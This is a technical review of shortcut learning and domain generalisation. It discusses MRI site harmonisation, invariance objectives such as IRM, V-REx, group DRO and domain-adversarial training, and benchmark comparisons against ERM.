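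Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize, which corrects each test sample several times, each time as if it belonged to a different class. A second model then combines the predictions. On simulated data that contained only site effects, the method lowered balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But on the sepsis data, it scored 0.86 when sites and outcomes were linked and 0.71 when they were balanced. Much of the higher score may come from that link, although the comparison isn't exact because the two sets contained different patients. All the tests used sites that were also in the training data.

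Researchers are still studying this problem. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* that current ways of including harmonisation in machine learning leak data, leave site effects behind or weaken true biological associations. Their method fills in plausible outcomes for the test data before correcting it. They report high accuracy that is not inflated when outcomes differ between sites.

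ComBat also needs enough data from every scanner. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) cites recommendations of at least 20 to 30 people per site, and notes that the method assumes a trait such as age has the same effect at every site. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* did not use ComBat because its data included 595 scans from one manufacturer's scanners and only 11 from another's, and nearly all the scans from one period came from a single scanner.

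### Harmonisation at a new hospital

ComBat has no estimated shift or scale for a hospital that wasn't in the training data. As *Distributed Harmonization* points out, it can't correct for an unseen site without a new fit, which requires a batch of scans from that site. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* takes this approach and aligns measurements from new sites with the training data before it applies the network.

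Correcting for differences between sites with ComBat can improve accuracy considerably. *Graph Convolutional Networks Reveal Network-Level Functional Dysconnectivity in Schizophrenia* held out one site at a time and tried to recognise schizophrenia from the connections between brain regions. ComBat raised the balanced accuracy of a graph network from 61.0% to 79.1%, and that of a simpler classifier from 62.3% to 73.4%. ComBat needs data from each site it corrects, so these figures probably apply to a hospital that can supply a batch of scans first, not to the first patient there. They would also be too high if the correction used the held-out patients' diagnoses.

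Fitting ComBat on all the data before the split can inflate the score, even when the fit doesn't use labels. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* showed this with simulated data and with scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. In the simulations, the score was inflated more when each site contributed few people.

Other methods correct the image itself. Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026), in *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*, trained a network to separate a scan's anatomy from its appearance and redraw the scan in a neutral style. The network needs no refitting for a new scanner, and the test scans included scanner models and manufacturers absent from its training. After harmonisation, the AUROC for Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.857 to 0.899, and the average error in predicting age fell from 4.08 to 2.81 years. Both gains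 are uncertain, because each is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the results before harmonisation.

Redrawing an image can also damage it. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* applied a version of ComBat to whole scans, which blurred them and degraded the boundary between grey and white matter. The study did not use these images for classification.

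A correction that makes images look alike may still leave a signature that a network can use, as in the photoacoustic images. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports the same problem in brain scans, where networks could still identify the site after the researchers had harmonised the brightness values, and even after they had removed all brightness information.

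The safest way to estimate a scanner's effect is to measure it separately from the disease. Researchers can scan the same volunteers or test object on every machine, though this is expensive and has to be repeated as the machines change. The engineer could do it cheaply by recording one pump with both sensors. When such scans are impossible, *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* recommends estimating the correction from healthy people only and then applying it to patients as well. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington’s disease* similarly matched healthy people from six scanners by demographic traits, as a substitute for scanning the same volunteers on all six.

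### Balanced classes and more days

Balancing the classes across devices requires knowing which device produced each sample, but not how the device changes the signal. In the photoacoustic study, balancing made the networks fair even though the instrument's signature remained in the images. Because balancing doesn't alter the samples, it can't remove a core feature from them, but it can leave too few samples. Nieto and colleagues started with 3,517 sepsis patients and had 648 left after excluding small hospitals and balancing the rest. Planning the balance before collecting data avoids this loss.

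A balanced dataset may also give a lower score, because the shortcut no longer helps. Without any correction, the AUROC for dementia or mild impairment was 0.81 with unbalanced sites and 0.71 with balanced ones. The two datasets contained different patients, but Nieto and colleagues also attribute the higher scores on unbalanced data to site effects. Balancing removes the correlation between known devices and the label, but it doesn't prepare a network for a new device. Neither Nieto and colleagues nor the photoacoustic team tested balanced training on a device or site absent from the training data, so its benefit there is unmeasured.

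Collecting data on more days or devices can remove the shortcut without any knowledge of the nuisance variables, but the evidence from real radios is mixed. AlHazbi and colleagues found no improvement with raw samples when they increased the number of training runs from one to 12. This is consistent with the emulation, where training on 20 days without augmentation also failed. But in the cross-receiver study, training with five receivers raised accuracy by about 11 points.

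The conditions on the added days may matter more than the number of days. In Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui's recordings, the network given raw samples lost little accuracy on a new day but about half of it at a new distance. Several more days with the transmitters in the same place would have added little variety to the channels. The engineer should move the sensors between recording days, restart them and let the hall's temperature vary, while recording every class under each set of conditions.

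## Can a training objective make the network ignore the shortcut?

If the engineer can't record the missing pairs of pump and sensor, she can still change the formula that training minimises. ERM averages the loss over all the clips, regardless of which day each came from. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue that this pooling discards useful evidence. Suppose the hum agrees with the label in 80% of clips on one day and 90% on another, while the rattle is equally reliable on both. The difference between the days is a reason to distrust the hum. Invariance methods rely on such differences, so they require a record of which environment each training sample came from.

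They can't rescue the original recordings, because a network that uses only the hum makes no errors on either day.

### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST, which Pezeshki and colleagues also used. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and some of the labels are wrong. Each image is coloured red or green according to its assigned label, with a different share of exceptions in each environment.

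| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

A network that classifies images by colour is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. The table below gives the measured accuracies. The grey-image network used ordinary training, but its images had no colour.

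| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The invariance method lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the network that received no colour information, even though the method had no information about which feature was spurious.

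ERM is at a disadvantage here because the wrong labels make colour the better cue in training. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to do well when some rule makes no errors in any environment, although it may need data from many environments to find that rule.

### Comparing the environments during training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. Training has to

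minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over all training environments, on the condition that w is the best classifier for Φ in each of them.

A representation that keeps only the colour violates this condition. The best classifier using it would be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies the condition, because the best classifier using it would be 75% confident in both environments.

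Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment for every representation that training considers. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a number fixed at 1. Training minimises

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether the loss in one environment would fall if all outputs were slightly larger or smaller. If it would, the objective adds a penalty scaled by λ.

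*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to calculate by hand. Shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. If the output is c times the colour, the derivative is c² − 0.6c in the first training environment and c² − 0.8c in the second. Only c = 0 makes both derivatives zero. If the output is c times the shape, the derivative is c² − 0.5c in both environments, which is zero at c = 0.5.

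The best colour rule for the pooled data has c = 0.7. Its losses in the two environments add up to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, so ERM selects it. But its derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so once λ exceeds about 24, the penalty raises its total objective above that of the shape rule.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) compares the losses directly. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimises

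Σ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where m is the number of environments. If we use error rates as losses, the colour rule has losses of 0.2 and 0.1, with a sum of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a loss of 0.25 in both environments, so its sum is 0.5 and its variance is zero. V-REx prefers the shape rule when β is above 80. With the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, it scored 68.7% on the test environment.

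The name refers to continuing the trend between the environments. The colour rule's error rate rises from 10% in one environment to 20% in the other, so in a third environment, one step further in the same direction, it would be 30%, worse than the shape rule's 25%.

V-REx has a disadvantage when some environments are harder than others. If the hall is noisier on Tuesday, the rattle rule has a higher loss on Tuesday than on Monday, and V-REx can reduce the variance in loss by making the network worse on Monday. IRM allows the losses to differ as long as the same classifier is best on both days. IRM did well in simulations with unequal noise, where V-REx performed poorly.

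V-REx did better when the mix of digits or colours also differed between the training environments. The REx paper tried 340 settings for each method at each level of imbalance. At some strong imbalances, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 2.0% to 23.7% of the trials, depending on what was unbalanced. A user without test data could therefore easily have missed the settings that worked.

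Neither penalty has much effect once a network has memorised its training data, because the losses in every environment, their derivatives and their variance are then all close to zero. The wrong labels in Colored MNIST help prevent this, because a network can reach a low loss only by memorising individual images.

### Making the environments indistinguishable

Domain-adversarial training acts on the features instead of the losses. One part of the network extracts features, a second predicts the label from them, and a third predicts the environment. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains all three at once with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the environment predictor. This layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The feature extractor therefore minimises

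L_label − λ · L_environment,

while the environment predictor minimises L_environment as usual. The predictor tries to recognise the environment and the extractor tries to prevent it. As *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains, the aim is to obtain features that predict the label but do not depend on the environment.

In effect, this turns the detectability test from the photoacoustic study into a training objective. The method was designed to label samples from a new environment, and it can train on unlabelled samples from that environment. The engineer could therefore record pumps in a new factory and include the clips in training without knowing which pumps are worn.

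Correlation alignment (CORAL) needs no environment predictor. For two environments, it adds a penalty proportional to

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²,

where m is the average of the features in an environment and C is their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each feature varies and how the features vary together. This is easier to train, but it leaves any differences that don't affect the averages or covariances.

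Both methods can do harm when a class is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose 10% of the clips are from worn pumps on Monday and 50% on Tuesday. If the features have the same distribution on both days, the network must label the same share of clips "worn" on both. Whatever that share is, its error rates on the two days add up to at least 40%, even if the rattle identifies every worn pump. A network that labeled 10% of clips "worn" could make no errors on Monday, but it would miss at least four-fifths of Tuesday's worn pumps.

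A class-conditional version avoids this error by comparing worn clips only with worn clips and intact clips only with intact clips. But if Tuesday's worn pumps are more badly worn than Monday's, the method will also train the network to hide that difference, even though it comes from the core feature.

Ordinary alignment can also miss a shortcut, as it does in Colored MNIST. About half the images are red in each training environment, so a network that keeps only the colour satisfies the alignment objective. Class-conditional alignment would penalise this, because the share of red images within a class differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that such a method could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM.

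### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest loss of any group,

minimise max(R₁, …, R_G),

where G is the number of groups. Its aim is good accuracy in the worst group, which is not the same as invariance. A network may use a spurious feature as long as this doesn't raise the highest loss.

On Colored MNIST, with the two training environments as the groups, the method scored only 22.3% on the test. The colour rule's worst error rate across the two groups is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so the method favours the colour rule. If the engineer instead defines four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, the colour rule is always wrong in the two groups where colour contradicts the label. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in every group, so the method now favours the shape rule.

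Defining the groups this way requires knowing the spurious feature and labelling it in every training sample, which is feasible for a known sensor but not for an unknown trace of the recording day. Group DRO can help when the groups are known. The REx paper cites a study in which it significantly improved accuracy on the rare groups in Waterbirds, even with a network that classified all its training images correctly.

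Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, does not need group labels for the training samples. It trains a network briefly with ERM, collects the training samples that this network gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains a second network. In the earlier two-feature example, the hum agreed with the label in 95% of samples and a briefly trained classifier was wrong on exactly the other 5%. If those samples get 19 times the weight, the first step of the second training points along

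0.95 · (1, 5) + 0.05 · 19 · (1, −5) = (1.9, 0),

so the classifier starts with the rattle alone. This works only if the first network's errors are mainly the reversed samples. If many labels are wrong, the method also gives those more weight, and if no samples are reversed, it has nothing to correct.

Giving samples more weight also doesn't add new ones. As in the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues with duplicated images, weighting leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, so its benefit may fade in long training. The user has to choose the weight and the length of the first training run, usually with a validation set whose groups are known.

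Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a remedy in 2022 that takes less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. This can work because a network may extract the core feature but give it too little weight in its output. Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers have discarded. In the pump example, a few clips of several worn and several intact pumps, recorded on each sensor, might be enough to retrain the last layer.

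The methods therefore need different information.

| Method | What training aims for | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The same classifier is best in every environment | Environment of every sample |
| V-REx | Equal losses | Environment of every sample |
| Adversarial training, CORAL | Features with the same distribution | Environment of every sample, but labels for only some |
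| Group DRO | Low loss in the worst group | Group of every sample |
| Just Train Twice | Fewer errors on samples that ERM gets wrong | Groups in a validation set |
| Retraining the last layer | A better weighting of existing features | A small balanced dataset |

### Two days may not be enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many environments IRM needs. In its model, the core features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while the averages of d spurious features depend on the environment. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, and the network learns linear features of the data, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best rule without spurious features when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, even with unlimited samples from each, a rule that also uses spurious features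 can satisfy the IRM condition and have a lower loss than that rule.

For example, suppose the sensors add two spurious sounds, a hum and a whistle, each with the same amount of random noise, and the label y is +1 or −1. On Monday, the hum averages y and the whistle averages 3y. On Tuesday, the hum averages 3y and the whistle averages y. Each sound's relation to the label changes between days, so IRM would reject either one alone. But their sum averages 4y on both days, and the same classifier is best for it on both.

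IRM will therefore use the sum, because it helps predict the label. If both sounds reverse on Wednesday, that part of the prediction will be wrong. A third training day with averages of 2y and 1y would show that the sum changes between days, because it would average 3y on that day. Real recordings may contain hundreds of such traces, and Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it unlikely that there would be more environments than traces.

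For networks that can combine features in any way, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" describes a solution that only appears invariant. It ignores the spurious features when their values are typical of the training environments and otherwise uses them as ERM would. This network gives the same answers as the ideal one on nearly all the training data, and its penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives nearly the same answers as ERM. If the spurious features are also strongly reversed there, it can be wrong on more than 97% of samples. The paper extends these results to V-REx and similar methods.

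This proves that a bad solution with a low penalty exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that hardly overlap, so the network can distinguish them. They cite *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) for the argument that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap considerably. In the pump example, the hum volumes should therefore cover largely the same range each day, even though they go with different labels.

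Some problems also need fewer environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar linear result that required many environments, but they called it pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues explain when this can happen. If inputs and labels take only finitely many values and the environments follow a smooth enough formula (an analytic one), almost any two environments are enough to identify everything that stays invariant under that formula. Colored MNIST meets these conditions because its environments differ in only one number, the reliability of the colour. However, the proof is for the exact version of IRM, and the practical penalty can fail even on such problems.

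### A zero penalty for a rule that uses colour

To show this, Kamath and colleagues changed how often shape and colour agree with the label in their version of Colored MNIST. Shape now agrees 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% at test time. The table gives the output of three rules for a shape that indicates +1.

| Rule | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees with shape | Test loss |
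|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Zero practical penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The rule with a penalty of zero depends on colour more than the ERM rule does, because the penalty measures only whether multiplying all outputs by the same number would reduce the loss. When colour disagrees with shape, the average label is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, so an output of 0.29 is too low in both. When they agree, the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, so an output of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. These errors cancel in each environment's derivative. The exact condition would detect them because it applies to each output value separately.

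Adding training environments does not solve this problem if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. The harm is limited because all three rules have the same sign as the shape, so they are right on 90% of test samples. Colour affects only the confidence of the zero-penalty rule, which is too high when colour and shape agree and too low when they disagree. In experiments with real coloured digits and a neural network, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, although the calculation predicts a higher loss for IRMv1.

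Random variation in the samples causes another problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the practical penalty would lead to the shape rule, then changed the percentages by at most half a point, as might happen in a finite dataset. With a strict penalty, the solution became to output zero for every image. A weaker penalty allows small differences, but then the user has to choose λ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

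### Choosing the settings without the test data

Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings for IRM, trying random settings and keeping the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, so the 50-point advantage came from an unequal comparison. When Kamath and colleagues ran both methods with 100 random settings, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original task. But the IRMv1 network that best met its training objective had a higher test loss than a rule that always outputs zero.

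Doing better with only the two training environments is hard. If a researcher trains on one and validates on the other, a colour rule scores 80% or 90% and a shape rule scores 75%, so validation favours the shortcut. An environment in which colour reverses would show that shape is the better rule, but adding that environment to the training data would also improve ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, included the choice of settings in their comparison. Domain generalization is the task of predicting well in an environment from which no data were available during training. They used their software, DomainBed, to compare nine methods, including ERM, IRM, group DRO, domain-adversarial training and CORAL, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time and trained on the others.

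Every method got 20 random settings per test environment, and the researchers repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose among the settings in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-out samples from the training environments,
- by leaving out one training environment at a time, or
- by accuracy on samples from the test environment, with only one look per setting.

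They do not consider the third a valid benchmark, because a user would not have those samples. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

Their main finding was that well-tuned ERM matched or exceeded the best results in the literature. The table combines some of their results with a later test of V-REx on the same benchmark. All values are average accuracies on unseen environments. Except for the earlier results, the settings were chosen on the training environments.

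| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Colored MNIST | – | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

ERM beat the earlier results partly because DomainBed used a larger network, ResNet-50, while most previous work on PACS and VLCS had used ResNet-18. DomainBed also used data augmentation. The last three columns are a fairer comparison, and they hardly differ.

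The 52% on Colored MNIST is an average over three test environments. When the environment with reversed colours is held out, a colour rule scores 10%. When either of the others is held out, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour no longer predicts the label in training, and a network can score up to 75% by shape. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to all three measured values. IRM and V-REx therefore seem to have lost their advantage in the case they were designed for once researchers could no longer use the test data to choose the settings.

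The other three datasets are a weaker test of invariance. PACS, for instance, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. The REx paper argues that we should not expect IRM to beat ERM under such conditions, and Arjovsky and colleagues also recognised this limit. The ties on PACS and Office-Home are therefore evidence that these methods are not a general remedy for new environments, but they are little evidence of whether a method can remove a strong shortcut.

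*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested a strong shortcut on another set of coloured digits. IRM was no better than ERM, although a network given grey images worked perfectly. In one version, each class had two colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. If the classes had no colours in common, colour identified the class without error in both environments, so IRM would not have penalised a network for using it.

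Two later benchmarks used changes that occur in practice. WILDS, from 2021, includes tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training data and pictures from new wildlife cameras. Wild-Time, from 2022, tests networks on data from later periods, including yearbook portraits like those used by Holzinger and Colletti. The invariance methods did not consistently beat ERM on either benchmark. They are also awkward to apply to changes over time, because somebody has to decide where one environment ends and the next begins.

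### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

On image benchmarks, the ranking has hardly changed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 85.5% for ERM, 86.2% for CORAL, 84.4% for group DRO, 83.7% for domain-adversarial training and 83.5% for IRM. A method from 2025 reaches 86.5%, one point above ERM. These figures come from earlier publications, not from a new test under equal conditions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites the strength of well-tuned ERM as the reason for running a similar benchmark on models that combine several kinds of input.

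Larger published gains can shrink when another team repeats the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) re-ran ERM and a method called IB-ERM on TerraIncognita, a set of animal photographs from four locations. As before, each location served in turn as the test environment.

| Source of the result | ERM | IB-ERM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier publications | 46.1% | 56.4% | 10.3 |
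| Re-run in 2026 | 49.0% | 50.3% | 1.3 |

ERM improved by about three points in the new runs and IB-ERM fell by six. IB-ERM's remaining advantage came from two of the four locations. The methods were nearly equal at the third, and ERM was 2.4 points better at the fourth. On Office-Home, ERM was 1.5 points ahead on average.

Large pretrained models have changed the scores more than any of these objectives. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained classifiers on features from the CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 image model families. One of its linear classifiers averaged 98.59% on PACS, about 13 points more than ERM with ResNet-50. Its method, DI-ERM, gives the classifier information about the image's style, such as the description "a pencil sketch", rather than hiding the environment from it. DI-ERM did better than ordinary pooled training in most cases, but the largest models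 gained little or nothing from it.

These scores don't show that pretrained models avoid shortcuts. Models trained on huge image collections have probably seen many sketches and cartoons, so the test environments may not be new to them. In pathology, large pretrained models still encoded which medical centre an image came from, and classifiers trained on their features used this information when it correlated with the diagnosis.

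*Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* reports tests on later days and new receivers, which are closer to the engineer's problem. It compares its own method, DRIFT, with ERM and other methods, including two earlier proposals, RIEI and the method of Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | Day 2 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.44% | 60.10% |
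| Domain-adversarial training | 64.12% | 60.44% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 64.32% | 61.80% |
| RIEI | 64.99% | 63.43% |
| DRIFT | 68.15% | 64.90% |

Here every alternative beat ERM, and DRIFT beat it by 7.7 points on the second day and 4.8 on the fourth. DRIFT is designed to separate the transmitter's features from the receiver's, and it uses adversarial training to align the features across receivers. This is a more specific task than making a network robust to any new environment, which may be why DRIFT helped more here than the general methods did on PACS.

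But the researchers who ran the test also invented the method that did best, and results reported by a method's inventors shrank on TerraIncognita. The training data also came from several receivers but only one day, so the networks had no examples of how signals change from day to day. Domain-adversarial training beat ERM by almost four points on the second day but by only 0.3 on the fourth. A fairer test of whether these methods work on a new day would train them on recordings from several days, label each day as an environment, and train ERM on the same recordings, trying the same number of settings.
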